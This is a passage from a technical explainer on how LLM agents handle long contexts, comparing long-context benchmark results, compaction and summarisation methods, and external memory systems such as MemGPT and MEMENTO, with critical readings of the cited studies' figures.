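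Two of the results don't fit simple explanations of context rot. All 18 models did better when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text than when it left the essays in order. Chroma doesn't know why, and says its experiments don't explain what causes the decline. The hidden fact's position also made no notable difference to whether models found it, though "Lost in the Middle" might suggest it would. But when models had to copy out a long list of repeated words containing one different word, they placed that word most accurately when it came near the beginning.

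In another experiment, closer to ordinary use, Chroma gave the models 306 questions about past conversations between a user and an assistant, such as how many days passed between a gardening workshop and planting tomatoes. Each question came either with the full history, about 113,000 tokens on average, or with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did much better with the short version. Reasoning before answering helped with both versions but didn't close the gap.

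Chroma sells retrieval software, so it has an interest in showing that models do badly when they receive everything at once. But it released its code, and its comparison of the same question in short and long text is fair. The larger problem is that developers have since replaced the models it tested. The study is still good evidence that context rot exists, but it doesn't reliably show how large the effect is in the models of late 2026.

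### How far scores have risen

Scores on MRCR v2 with eight similar items have risen greatly since then. The table shows results for the longest conversations, roughly half a million to a million tokens, and lists each developer's models in order of release.

| Developer | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.5% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% or 78.3% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 32.2% |
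| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.3% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 36.6% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 55.5% |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.3 | 98.1% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 18.5%, came out in September 2025, and GPT-6 Astra, which scored 96.3%, came out a year later, in September 2026. OpenAI also reports 100% for Astra on conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens. On this test, at least, the newest models can use nearly all of their context windows.

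Small differences between developers' scores mean little, because the developers use different settings. Anthropic let Sonnet 4.5 reason for up to 64,000 tokens. Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% with the same limit and 76.0% at maximum effort, where the model controls how long it reasons. OpenAI reports its model's best score at any effort level. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* compares the new model at its "max" setting with the old one at "xhigh", so some of the improvement may come from extra reasoning. Meta's page labels the test only "MRCR", but its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol match OpenAI's for the eight-item version, which suggests it is the same test.

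Settings and methods of averaging can change a score considerably. *Long Context Benchmarks* found three different figures for GPT-5.2 on inputs of up to 256,000 tokens: 63.9%, 70.0% and 77.0%. Differences of this size could change the ranking of similar models, but they don't explain a rise from 18.5% to 96.3%. A more serious concern is that the improvement may not carry over to other tasks. MRCR v2 is public, so a developer could easily generate thousands of similar conversations for training. A model trained on them might get very good at finding the third poem about rain in a conversation without improving much at other tasks.

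### Why Claude Opus 4.7 scored lower

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 two months after Opus 4.6 and presented it as an improvement for long-running work, but the new model scored more than 40 points lower on the longest conversations. The score also fell on shorter inputs of up to 256,000 tokens, from 91.9% to 59.2%.

The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, suggests that Opus 4.6 scored so well by using a very large reasoning budget, which Opus 4.7 doesn't support. This can be only part of the explanation, because Sonnet 4.5 had the same 64,000-token budget and scored 18.5%. Opus 4.6 also did about as well when it chose how much to reason, scoring 93.0% on inputs of up to 256,000 tokens. Opus 4.7 might still choose to reason less.

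Opus 4.7 also splits text into tokens differently. According to Latent.Space's *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), the same text can take up to 35% more tokens than before. A 256,000-token conversation could therefore grow to about 346,000 tokens, but Opus 4.6 scored at least 76% on much longer conversations.

Boris Cherny of Anthropic responded that MRCR gives too much weight to tricking models with distractors, and that GraphWalks better indicates how well they reason over long inputs in practice, according to Latent.Space. He said Anthropic was phasing MRCR out, and pointed to a rise on GraphWalks from 38.7% for Opus 4.6 to 58.6% for Opus 4.7. His criticism may be a good reason to prefer GraphWalks, but it doesn't explain why the MRCR score fell.

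The GraphWalks figures were also less impressive than they looked. Half the problems in Anthropic's million-token set were only 256,000 tokens long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, gives separate scores for the two lengths:

| GraphWalks task | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search, 256,000 tokens | 61.1% | 76.9% | 85.9% | 73.7% |
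| Breadth-first search, 1 million tokens | 16.3% | 40.3% | 68.1% | 45.4% |
| Parents, 256,000 tokens | 95.4% | 93.6% | 99.3% | 90.1% |
| Parents, 1 million tokens | 48.6% | 56.6% | 83.3% | 58.5% |

Cherny's 38.7% is exactly the average of 61.1% and 16.3%, and his 58.6% that of 76.9% and 40.3%. So Opus 4.6, despite its outstanding MRCR score, was very poor at following links through a million tokens. Opus 4.7 was 24 points better at this but more than 40 points worse at MRCR. Which model had the longer usable context therefore depends on the task.

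Opus 4.8 is better than both on every GraphWalks task, but its breadth-first search score still falls by about 18 points between 256,000 tokens and a million, partly because the graph is larger. Anthropic's customers can't check the million-token results, because the problems are slightly too long for the window they can buy, and Anthropic ran them with an internal setting. Anthropic also reworded the breadth-first question and changed how empty answers are scored to remove ambiguities, so comparisons with other developers' scores are less certain.

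Developers have also stopped reporting the same tests. Anthropic's long-context section for Opus 4.8 gives only GraphWalks results, while OpenAI lists only MRCR v2 under long context for GPT-6 Astra. A buyer can't tell from these documents which model makes better use of a million tokens.

### When the context is the agent's own past work

If an agent's model scores 98% on MRCR v2 at a million tokens, its harness can give it the whole record of a 300-step run, and the model can probably reproduce the third version of a file when the user asks for it. A year earlier, it probably couldn't have. But an agent seldom gets such a clear request while it works. Suppose the user asks it at step 3 to keep a folder, and at step 280 it is about to delete that folder. No one prompts it to look for the earlier message, so it has to recognise that the message is relevant before it can use its ability to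 find it.

A model can also score well on both tests without being able to tell which facts in an agent's history have gone out of date, because the facts in these tests stay the same. The third poem about rain is still the third poem at the end of the conversation, and the links in GraphWalks never change.

Cherny's criticism of MRCR applies less to agents than to people asking questions about documents. An agent may read the same file five times while editing it and print an almost identical test log after every change, so its context fills with near duplicates without anyone trying to trick it. MRCR is fairly realistic in this respect, although an agent usually needs the latest version, which is easier to specify than the third of eight.

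MRCR and GraphWalks also use text that the model being tested didn't write. An agent's context contains its own mistakes, and Sinha and colleagues found that a model's past errors can lower its accuracy even when the length of the history stays the same. Neither test measures whether a model can recognise that something it wrote 400,000 tokens ago was wrong.

Finally, each test problem requires only one answer, but an agent may need to use its history hundreds of times. Even rare mistakes add up over that many steps, so a model could score almost perfectly on a long-context test and still be unreliable over a long run. Running the same agent with a 200,000-token window and a million-token window tests this more directly.

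## Compaction, or replacing old history with something shorter

Compaction replaces older history in an agent's context with something shorter, usually a summary, so that a run can continue when the context window would otherwise be full. *ReFold* (Su, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in which only 7.8% of agent sessions triggered compaction, but those sessions used 44.2% of all the tokens.

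### Four ways to shorten a history

The crudest method is truncation, in which the harness deletes the oldest messages, or everything except the last few turns. This needs no extra call to a model, but the agent keeps no record of the deleted steps.

Clearing old tool results, also known as observation masking, is gentler. The harness keeps each old tool call but replaces its output with a short placeholder. The agent can still see that it opened a file at step 5, but must reopen the file to read it. This frees a lot of space, but it can't keep the context below a fixed size because the agent's own commands and reasoning keep accumulating. Su and colleagues compared six methods on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks with a context limit of 16,000 tokens. Summarising never exceeded the limit, while the other five methods exceeded it in 38 to 86% of runs.

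When a harness summarises, it has a model write a summary of the history, which replaces the original text in the context. This shortens everything, including the agent's reasoning. People who say "compaction" without qualifying it usually mean summarisation.

In reversible folding, the harness keeps the full history outside the context and shows the model a shortened version, with labels it can use to restore the original. In ReFold, the model adds two short fields to each response: a line describing the current step, and the numbers of any recent steps whose output it no longer needs. The harness then reduces those steps to one-line notes. If the model later needs one of them, it issues a restore command, and the harness adds the original output at the end of the context. Su and colleagues tested this with two open models on five sets of 50 tasks, and report that it cut token use by a factor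 of up to 2.5 without lowering success rates.

*Folio* (Ruan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives every tool call a permanent label, such as t3.12 for the twelfth call of the third turn. If that call returned a table of 900 rows, folding replaces the table in the context with one line containing the label, the name of the tool and the number of rows. The agent can use the label to look up a single row, or run a program over the whole table and receive only the answer. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the model, Folio solved 66 of 75 tasks, compared with 54 for the same harness with ordinary summaries. A fold took a median of 0.6 seconds, while a summary took 101 seconds. Folding is faster because the harness only selects from notes that already exist.

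Ruan and colleagues, like Su and colleagues, tested their own system, so these results need independent confirmation. With reversible folding, the harness no longer has to predict correctly what the agent will need, but the agent still has to recognise that it needs something before it can request it.

### One compaction, step by step

Summarising is the default in most coding harnesses, according to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. They used OpenCode, an open-source harness, which works as follows:

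1. After each of the model's turns, the harness compares the number of tokens in the context with a threshold.
2. If the context has reached the threshold, the harness asks the model for a summary. The prompt asks what the agent has done, what it is working on, which files it is changing and what comes next. It also asks for important technical decisions and for any user requests or constraints that should persist.
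3. The harness starts a fresh context with the original system instructions, word for word, followed by the summary.
4. It adds an instruction to continue, and the agent carries on. Any files the agent has written are still in the sandbox.

Some harnesses also keep a word-for-word copy of the last few turns, the files the agent is editing, or the user's original request. In the experiments by Salle and colleagues, the summary replaced the request too, so the agent knew only what the summary said about its task.

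Compaction also throws away the cached computation for the old history, so the model has to process the summary at full price. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, a 5,000-token summary costs 4 cents at the first step after a restart, the same as reading 200,000 tokens of old history from the cache. After that, the summary costs a tenth of a cent per step, while the old history would still cost 4 cents. Writing the summary also costs money, but a run with many steps left soon saves more than that.

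If the context fills up again, the model summarises its earlier summary along with the newer history. A detail with a 90% chance of surviving each compaction therefore has a 35% chance of surviving ten.

To see what can go missing, suppose an agent has spent 60 steps on a fault in a shop's software. Its history takes up 150,000 tokens and includes these events:

- The user asks the agent to find out why the nightly sales report shows wrong totals and to fix it, without changing anything in the billing folder.
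- At step 11, the agent suspects a time-zone error, tests the idea and rules it out.
- At step 23, it discovers that the report counts some refunds twice. It suspects the script import.py but doesn't check.
- At step 31, it changes report.py to skip the duplicates, and the total for March is now right.
- At step 38, it runs the tests, and 41 of 42 pass. The other one, which concerns leap years, failed before the change as well.

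The model then writes this summary:

> The task is to correct the totals in the nightly sales report. They are wrong because import.py records some refunds twice. I changed report.py to skip the duplicates, and the March total is now right. Of the 42 tests, 41 pass. I still need to repair import.py and fix the failing leap-year test.

This summary reads well and is mostly true, but it leaves out that the agent has ruled out time zones, so the agent may test them again. It presents the agent's suspicion about import.py as a fact, so the agent may "repair" a script that works. The agent will also spend time on a leap-year fault unrelated to the request. Finally, the summary omits that the billing folder is off limits.

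The agent can recover some of this from the disk. For example, if the project keeps old versions of its files, the agent can run the leap-year test on the version from before its change. But the restriction on the billing folder was only in the user's message, so the agent can't look it up.

### When to compact

Most harnesses wait to compact until the context reaches 90 to 95% of the window, according to Salle and colleagues. Others compact much earlier. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites advice from Anthropic to compact at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some kinds of work and at 50,000 to 100,000 for more complex tasks. Waiting exposes the model to context rot for longer, but compacting early means compacting more often, and each summary may lose something. A fixed threshold also doesn't depend on what the agent is doing, so compaction may interrupt a calculation.

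In *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the model decide when to compact. At regular intervals, their harness asks the model whether to compact and gives it a short list of conditions. The model should compact if it has just settled part of the task or is nearing an answer, and continue if it is stuck or in the middle of a derivation. It has to support its decision with quotations from its history. If it decides to continue, the harness removes the question from the context.

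The researchers compared this with simpler methods on three sets of 150 search questions. The table shows average accuracy for three open-weight models. The methods in the middle three rows acted when the context reached 30% of the window.

| Method | GLM-4.7-Flash | MiniMax-M2.5 | MiMo-V2-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compaction | 36.6% | 54.6% | 48.9% |
| Delete the whole history | 38.2% | 57.5% | 52.1% |
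| Keep only the last three turns | 41.2% | 59.6% | 55.4% |
| Summarise | 41.5% | 59.3% | 54.7% |
| Summarise when the model chooses | 46.4% | 63.9% | 59.2% |

Even deleting the whole history worked better than keeping it. Context rot may be part of the reason, but runs without compaction also had to stop when the window was full, while the others could keep searching. More surprisingly, summarizing at a fixed threshold did no better than keeping only the last three turns. Summaries were clearly worthwhile only when the model itself triggered them.

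When GLM-4.7-Flash could compact at any time without the list of conditions, its accuracy was 41.0%, no better than with a fixed threshold. Li and colleagues tested only open-weight models, and they suggest that stronger ones may not need the list to choose a good moment.

They also claim that their method matches or beats fixed-interval summaries at a fraction of the cost, but their own search figures don't support the claim about cost. Their method cost 7 cents per question against 5 for fixed-interval summaries with GLM-4.7-Flash, 8 against 6 with MiniMax-M2.5, and 13 against 14 with MiMo-V2-Flash. The savings of roughly half are relative to no compaction at all.

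A test on competition mathematics shows how much the timing of compaction can matter. Qwen3-4B, a small model, worked on each problem through twelve compactions at fixed intervals. Across all attempts, its answer changed from wrong to right 1,486 times after a compaction and from right to wrong 1,009 times. Its final accuracy was 41.4%. If the harness had skipped compaction whenever the current answer was right, accuracy would have been 52.9%. A real harness can't do this because it doesn't have the correct answers, but the gap roughly indicates the harm from badly timed compaction. Letting the model choose when to compact raised accuracy to 45.5%, which closed about a third of the gap.

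### Checking a summary against what the agent does next

A harness that compacts in the usual way can't easily detect a bad summary, because the agent works from the summary and its next steps will seem sensible. The Slipstream paper describes a search agent that had three candidate answers and had partly verified one, Tom. The summary listed only the other two as awaiting verification, and the agent never went back to Tom, who was the right answer. In a coding run, the task was to remove calls to a function from one file and leave another file alone. The summary changed this to removing the function everywhere, and the agent broke the program.

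Slipstream avoids this by letting the agent continue with its full history while a second process writes the summary. By the time the summary is ready, the agent has usually taken two to four more steps that don't depend on it. A judge model then checks whether the summary contains the facts the agent used in those steps, and whether an agent reading the summary would go on to do the same thing. If the summary passes, the harness replaces the old history with it and keeps the newest steps in full. Otherwise, the harness first repairs the summary using the judge's criticisms.

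In the Tom example, the agent with the full history would have kept verifying Tom. The judge would see that the summary didn't mention him as a candidate, and the harness could add him back.

Slipstream compared this with ordinary compaction, using two open models with 9 billion and 36 billion parameters. Success rose by 2.6 to 8.8 percentage points on coding tasks and by 1.3 to 4.6 points on search questions. Runs also took 11 to 40% less time, because the agent no longer waited for summaries. Running the two processes side by side without the judge saved time but didn't improve accuracy, so the accuracy gain came from checking the summaries.

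The judge rejected at most 8.5% of the summaries, but this could still help explain the large gains because the harness compacted often, at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens in the coding runs. If a run compacts five times and the judge rejects 7% of summaries, about 30% of runs will contain at least one repair.

The method depends on mistakes showing up quickly. In the coding runs, 88% of the traced errors affected the agent's behaviour within three steps, and in the search runs all of them did within two. These runs were short, however. In a run of several hundred steps, the agent may need a fact long after the judge has approved a summary without it. The judge would also have no reason to notice that a summary had left out the billing folder if none of the next few steps involved it.

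### Training models to compact

Developers can also train a model to write summaries that it can work from. Cursor, which makes a code editor, does this in the reinforcement learning for its Composer model, according to Salle and colleagues. During a practice task, the model summarises its history and continues from the summary. If it leaves out something important, it is less likely to finish the task and get the reward. The model can therefore learn what to keep for later steps without anyone defining a good summary.

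*CompactionRL*, a 2026 paper by Yujiang Li and colleagues, also applies reinforcement learning to agents that compact their context. ReSum, an earlier system for search agents, trains a separate model to write the summaries and trains the agent to reason from them. The drawback of all such training is that the model learns to keep whatever the reward depends on. If the reward depends only on finishing the task, training does little to teach the model to keep an instruction that doesn't affect the result.

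### Clearing old results against summarising

Summarising takes an extra call to a model, which clearing old tool results does not. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on SWE-bench Verified with a harness called SWE-agent. Agents that replaced old results with placeholders solved about as many problems as those that summarised, at lower cost. Salle and colleagues point out that these runs were much shorter than the ones they studied, and that both methods kept the original task in the context.

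The saving can disappear when the provider charges less for cached text. In the comparison by Su and colleagues, the harness cleared another old result at almost every step, so it kept losing cached computation. Only 23% of the input came from the cache, compared with 84% when the harness left the history unchanged. The lost caching added 5.1 cents per task, or 31% of a total of about 16 cents. Summarising cost 11.4 cents per task, including the summaries themselves, but added about two and a half minutes.

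A harness can avoid most of this loss by clearing results in batches. The version that Salle and colleagues tested clears results only when it can free at least 20,000 tokens, and ReFold changes the older part of the context only once every three steps. So clearing in batches may well be enough for short coding tasks, but longer runs will eventually also need a way to shorten the agent's own messages.

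### What happens when a tenth of the history remains

*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much compaction hurts performance by interrupting runs that had been going well. Its 200 tasks were 79 search questions, 96 coding problems from SWE-bench Verified, and 25 office tasks from a private collection. An agent had solved each task in all three attempts without compaction.

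The researchers took one successful run of each task and cut it 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through. A model compressed the history before the cut to about 10% of its length. The agent received the original task, word for word, and the compressed history. It continued from the cut with its files as they were at that point, and could take only as many further steps as the original run had needed. The same agent continued the run each time, so differences in success reflected the quality of the summaries.

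The agent finished 56.7% of the tasks on average across the twelve models that wrote its summaries. It finished 68.5% with the best summaries, written by Claude Opus 5, and 46.0% with the worst, written by Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro. On average, it finished 74% of the coding tasks, 43% of the search tasks and 32% of the office tasks.

Later cuts made search harder but coding easier. To find out why, the researchers also ran the agent with no history at all, and for coding they tried removing its earlier changes to the files as well:

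| Task and what the agent received | Cut at 25% | Cut at 50% | Cut at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, summary | 52.9% | 42.6% | 34.6% |
| Search, no history | 26.9% | 15.4% | 7.4% |
| Coding, summary and changed files | 64.0% | 72.7% | 86.1% |
| Coding, changed files only | 66.7% | 58.1% | 71.9% |
| Coding, original files only | 48.5% | 35.5% | 15.6% |

A coding agent stores much of its progress in the files it has changed. When its history was removed late in a task, it could still finish 71.9% of tasks by looking at the changed files, compared with 15.6% if it had to start again from the original files. A search agent doesn't change the web, so if it has ruled out six candidates and partly confirmed a seventh, that knowledge exists only in its context.

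Another reason the late coding cuts were easy is that the agent often had very little left to do. In 41% of the successful runs after a late cut, it finished within two steps.

For search, the summary raised the success rate by about 26 or 27 percentage points over having no history, wherever the cut came. Success with a summary fell by 18 points in longer runs, but success without any history fell by almost the same amount, so the summaries didn't become less valuable. After a late cut, the agent had more to rediscover and fewer steps in which to do it.

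The step limit probably also accounts for much of the overall loss. After the earliest cut, an agent that started a coding problem from scratch had about three-quarters of the original number of steps, and it solved only 48.5% of the problems it had previously solved every time. The researchers report no runs in which the agent kept its full history under the same limit. Some such runs would presumably have failed too, because a successful run can easily take a few more steps than the one that set the limit. The gap between 100% and 56.7% therefore overstates the damage done by the summaries.

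### Omission and distortion

CompAct-Bench used GPT-5.6 Sol to compare each history with its summary, item by item. The summaries preserved 69% of the items that mattered for continuing the task, omitted 25% and distorted 6%.

Omissions tend to waste time. When the summary left out an important fact, the agent was 18 percentage points more likely to repeat work it had already done, and it could easily run out of steps. More than 90% of failed runs of every kind ended because the agent reached the step limit. With a higher step limit, many of these agents might have rediscovered the missing facts and finished.

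Distortion is more dangerous because it can send an agent confidently in the wrong direction. The most common form was presenting an open hypothesis as settled, as in the invented summary's claim about import.py. This happened in 57% of the runs that failed before reaching the step limit and 46% of those that ran out of steps. Extra time won't help an agent that believes it already has the answer, because it sees no reason to check.

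These figures show only that certain errors and failures occurred together. A difficult history might be hard both to summarise and to continue from, whatever the summary contains. A model assigned most of the labels, though the researchers checked some of them by hand.

### Compaction in runs that last for hours

Salle and colleagues studied compaction under much more generous conditions and found far less damage. They chose three benchmarks on which an agent works for hours:

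- In PaperBench, the agent writes code to reproduce the results of a machine-learning paper. They used three papers.
- In ProgramBench, it rebuilds a program that it can run but whose source code it can't see. They used two programs.
- In PostTrainBench, it trains a small language model to do better on a given test. They used six combinations of model and test.

They first varied the compaction threshold between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have million-token windows, this made no measurable difference to the scores. GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run at the lowest threshold and twice at the highest, so frequent compaction doesn't seem to have hurt its scores.

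GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, did not. Its PaperBench score was 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens and above, where it matched the other models. Its ProgramBench scores hardly changed. The researchers suggest that newer models may write better summaries, or that models with long windows may have had more practice at continuing after compaction. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the fourth model in the study, compacted too rarely to provide much evidence.

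They then fixed the threshold at 160,000 tokens and compared plain self-summarising with four variations: also clearing old tool results, saving the full history to a file, removing old reasoning before writing the summary, and having the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 write it. None was measurably better than the plain version, and some were worse for particular models. GPT-5.4's PaperBench score fell from 0.59 to 0.43 when the harness removed its reasoning, and also when Haiku wrote the summaries. Haiku's summaries made no clear difference to Claude Opus 4.6. A developer who wants to save money by using a cheaper summariser therefore has to test it with the model that will use the summaries.

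Saving the full history didn't help, which is odd because the agent could in principle recover anything that was omitted. It even seemed to hurt GPT-5.3-Codex, whose score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. One possible reason is that the summary gave only the location of one enormous file. Folio's shortened history, by contrast, contains a separate label for each call, so the agent can see what it can retrieve.

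The samples in this study were very small, with two runs per task in each condition, or six PaperBench runs and four ProgramBench runs for each model at each threshold. Differences of several percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed, and the PostTrainBench scores varied too much to support any conclusion. The main scores leave out runs that failed to produce a valid result. The highest threshold was only 38% of a million-token window, so the study doesn't show what happens when an agent lets such a window fill up.

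The scores also don't measure everything that matters. The summaries often dropped rules about how the agent should do the task, and an agent can score well without following those rules.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

CompAct-Bench suggests that compaction causes many runs to fail that would otherwise have succeeded, while Salle and colleagues found that a capable model can go through compaction 15 times with no visible harm. The difference in available time probably explains much of this. An agent that has six or ten hours has time to reread a few files after each restart. In CompAct-Bench, successful coding runs typically used 86% of their remaining steps, so even a short detour could make a run fail.

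The two studies also score results differently. PaperBench and ProgramBench give partial credit, so an agent that forgets a detail might lose a few points. In CompAct-Bench, the same mistake can turn a success into a failure.

Files on disk matter too. In all three of the longer benchmarks, the agent can find its earlier work again. This was also true of CompAct-Bench's late coding cuts, which had the highest success rate of any group. But the office tasks also involved persistent files and had the lowest average. Successful office runs used 93% of their remaining steps, so the agent may have had too little time to consult the files, but with only 25 tasks it is hard to be sure.

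The severity of the cut is a less convincing explanation. CompAct-Bench's shortest coding histories averaged 2,300 tokens, so a summary a tenth as long had room for only about 170 words and was no more useful than having no history. In the study by Salle and colleagues, the model decided how long the summary should be. But Li and colleagues cut search histories to between a twentieth and an eightieth of their length, and accuracy still went up. The result probably depends on whether the summary has room for what the agent needs, and the task affects this more than the length of the history does.

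For some tasks, no summary of reasonable length would be enough. Salle and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent built on GPT-5 compacted its input as it went. It scored 70.5 on a set of search questions but 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs, where the answer depends on almost every line.

Compaction therefore seems fairly safe for the task score when a capable model has time to spare and its progress is saved in files. It is riskier for an agent that spends hours gathering evidence and keeps it only in its context. Such an agent could get some of the same protection by writing each finding to a file as it goes and noting whether it is confirmed or only suspected.

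## Notes and memory kept outside the window

Memory is information that an agent stores outside its context and can read back later, such as a file of findings. It can outlast the run, so an agent may start a new task with what it learned from earlier ones.

### Where an agent's information can live

An agent can draw on information in the model's weights, the context or an outside store. The weights hold what the model learned in training, such as how to write Python. Some researchers want to move information from the context into the weights by further training. *Cortex* (2026) judges such methods by whether the updated model does as well without that information in its context as the original did with it, and whether it keeps its other abilities. Most agents instead keep their memory as text in an outside store, and the model can use that text only after the harness copies it into the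 context.

Outside stores contain three kinds of material:

- Working notes concern the current task. They include to-do lists and the progress files that coding agents keep in long projects.
- Searchable records preserve past events, such as old messages and tool results. In the comparison by Su and colleagues, masking, trimming and summarising made 17 to 48% of all tool output impossible to recover, while a store that the agent could query lost nothing.
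- Distilled lessons are for later tasks. After several failures, an agent might write that a project's tests work only when the database is running.

External notes and memory help only if the agent writes the information down, something selects it at the right moment, and the model acts on it. For example, an agent might save the user's restriction on the billing folder in a notes file. If the harness copies the notes into the context after every compaction, the model will see the restriction. If the agent has to open the notes itself, it must first infer that they may contain something relevant.

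### MemGPT and paging

*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) borrows paging from operating systems. Paging lets a computer work on more data than fits in its main memory by moving pieces between memory and disk. MemGPT treats the context as main memory and a database as the disk.

Its context has three parts: fixed instructions, a small block of key facts that the model can edit, and a queue of recent messages. When the context reaches about 70% of the window, the harness inserts a warning so that the model can save information it may need later. At 100%, the harness replaces about half a window of messages with a summary. The original messages stay in the database, where the model can search for them. Search results come back a page at a time so that they don't fill the context.

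In one test, the model had to answer a question about five earlier conversations. GPT-4 was right 32.1% of the time with a summary of the conversations and 92.5% with MemGPT. But each conversation had only about a dozen messages. At the paper's estimate of 50 tokens per message, all five came to about 3,000 tokens, which would have fit in GPT-4's 8,192-token window. The test therefore shows how much a summary can lose, but it doesn't show that the model needed an outside store.

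### Choosing memories with a score

*Generative Agents* (2023) placed 25 simulated characters in a small town and recorded everything each one observed. The records soon outgrew the context, so the harness scored every record before an action and gave the model the best ones:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency is 0.995ʰ, where h is the number of simulated hours since the harness last retrieved the record. The model rates the importance of each new record from 1 to 10, with brushing one's teeth at 1 and a break-up at 10. Relevance measures how close the record is in meaning to the current situation. The harness rescales each quantity so that the lowest value among the records becomes 0 and the highest 1. The formula allows different weights for the three terms, but according to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), all three weights were 1 in the released code.

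Suppose a coding agent uses this score when it is about to edit a file in the billing folder. With invented values, three of its records might look like this:

| Record | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Rescaled total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user said not to change the billing folder (100 hours ago) | 0.606 | 9 | 0.7 | 0 + 1 + 0.8 = 1.80 |
| The agent listed the files in the billing folder (1 hour ago) | 0.995 | 2 | 0.8 | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2.00 |
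| The leap-year test failed (24 hours ago) | 0.887 | 4 | 0.3 | 0.72 + 0.29 + 0 = 1.01 |

The trivial file listing comes first, so a harness that retrieved only one record would miss the restriction. Retrieving a record also resets its recency, so records that aren't retrieved fall further behind. *Measure Before You Manage* (2026) adapts the score to coding agents with weights of 0.5 for recency, 2 for importance and 3 for relevance. In this example, those weights put the restriction first, by 4.4 to 3.5.

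Most memory systems that retrieve records from a database still use this kind of score, according to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards*. Many coding agents simply keep their notes in ordinary text files. For instance, the memory tool described in Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* lets the model create, read, update and delete files in a folder that persists between conversations. No formula ranks the files, so the model decides which to open. Anthropic says its coding agent, Claude Code, combines compaction with two memory systems that persist across sessions.

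### Loading everything or loading when needed

A harness can load all the notes at the start of a run or let the agent open them when it needs them. If everything is loaded, the agent doesn't have to remember to look, and with caching this may be cheap. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, keeping a 20,000-token file in the context for 300 steps costs about $1.36. But the file takes up space at every step, and a large store may not fit or may contain many near matches that distract the agent.

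Loading notes only when needed saves space in the context window, but the agent may never consult them. Salle and colleagues found no benefit from saving an agent's full history to a file, though they didn't establish whether this was because the agents rarely used the file. A store with several levels of detail is a compromise. In *Use and Disuse* (2026), a memory system called Hippocam answered one question from the first level it opened and another by following references down to a second level.

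*MEMENTO* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) compared loading a whole book into the context window with searching the book and reading passages as needed. On 4,708 questions about books, GLM-5.3, which has a million-token window, answered 74.3% correctly with the whole book loaded and 69.3% by searching. Searching cost about a third as much. More than half of the gap in accuracy came from one set of 426 questions, on which searching scored 43.4% and loading the book 75.8%. On the largest set, the two methods were practically equal. Loading the whole book therefore seems worth the extra money only for some kinds of question.

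### Anthropic's test of its memory tool

When Anthropic released the memory tool in September 2025, it reported results on an internal set of complex search tasks. Automatically clearing old tool results improved performance by 29% over the baseline, and combining clearing with the memory tool improved it by 39%.

If the 39% and 29% gains are relative to the same baseline, adding the memory tool to clearing improved performance by about 8% (1.39/1.29 ≈ 1.08). Anthropic gives neither the underlying scores nor the number of tasks, so the difference could be due to chance. It also reports no result for the memory tool without clearing. In a separate 100-turn test, clearing let agents finish work that would otherwise have failed when the context filled up. Much of the 29% gain may also come from preventing such failures.

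### Agents that don't take notes

An agent with a notes tool may not use it. In the MEMENTO experiments, the agent could hold at most about 20,000 tokens in its context, and some of the books were millions of tokens long. It could write a note at any time. When the window filled, the harness kept the task, the notes and any steps since the last note, and discarded everything else.

GPT-5.5 wrote no notes on 337 test questions. GLM-5.3 produced no valid notes in 12,000 practice runs, though the rules for validity were strict. They required at least one note in every window that filled up, and prohibited near duplicates and notes written before any new work. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, satisfied these rules in only about 6% of runs because it tended to write the same note several times in a row.

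Zhang, Hwang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B to take notes. They first had it imitate about 6,000 runs by GLM-5.3, to which GLM-5.3 had added notes afterwards. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers and valid notes. The finished agent, MEMENTO, answered 67.8% of the questions, compared with 36.9% for the untrained model in the same harness. Reinforcement learning alone did less well, because within 20 training steps the model almost stopped filling its window and so had little chance to learn what notes are for.

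Notes account for a fairly small part of the improvement, most of which came from the agent searching and answering better within one window. When the researchers limited the agent to a single window, training raised accuracy from 29.6% to 58.6%. Letting the trained agent continue from its notes added another 8.3 points, and retrying answers in which it had little confidence added 1 more.

The comparison with larger models also needs care. GPT-5.5 scored only 13.1% in this harness, mainly because it seldom gave its answer in the required format. Corrected for that, it scored 57.1%, about the same as with the whole book in its context. GLM-5.3 reached 69.3%, slightly more than MEMENTO, although its notes almost never met the rules. A strong model can probably manage without good notes here because it can search the book again. Managing without them would be harder for an agent whose evidence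 took hours of computation to produce. The trained model also filled its window only about once in every seven practice runs, so we can learn little from these results about agents that go through dozens of compactions.

### Stale notes and unchecked mistakes

A note may be accurate when the agent writes it and wrong an hour later. "All tests pass" can stop being true as soon as the agent edits the code. PoS, the harness built by Luo and colleagues, tries to avoid this by giving the model a description of the present in place of a record of the past. The idea comes from the mathematics of decisions under uncertainty, in which an agent's belief state is

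bₜ(s) = P(sₜ = s | hₜ),

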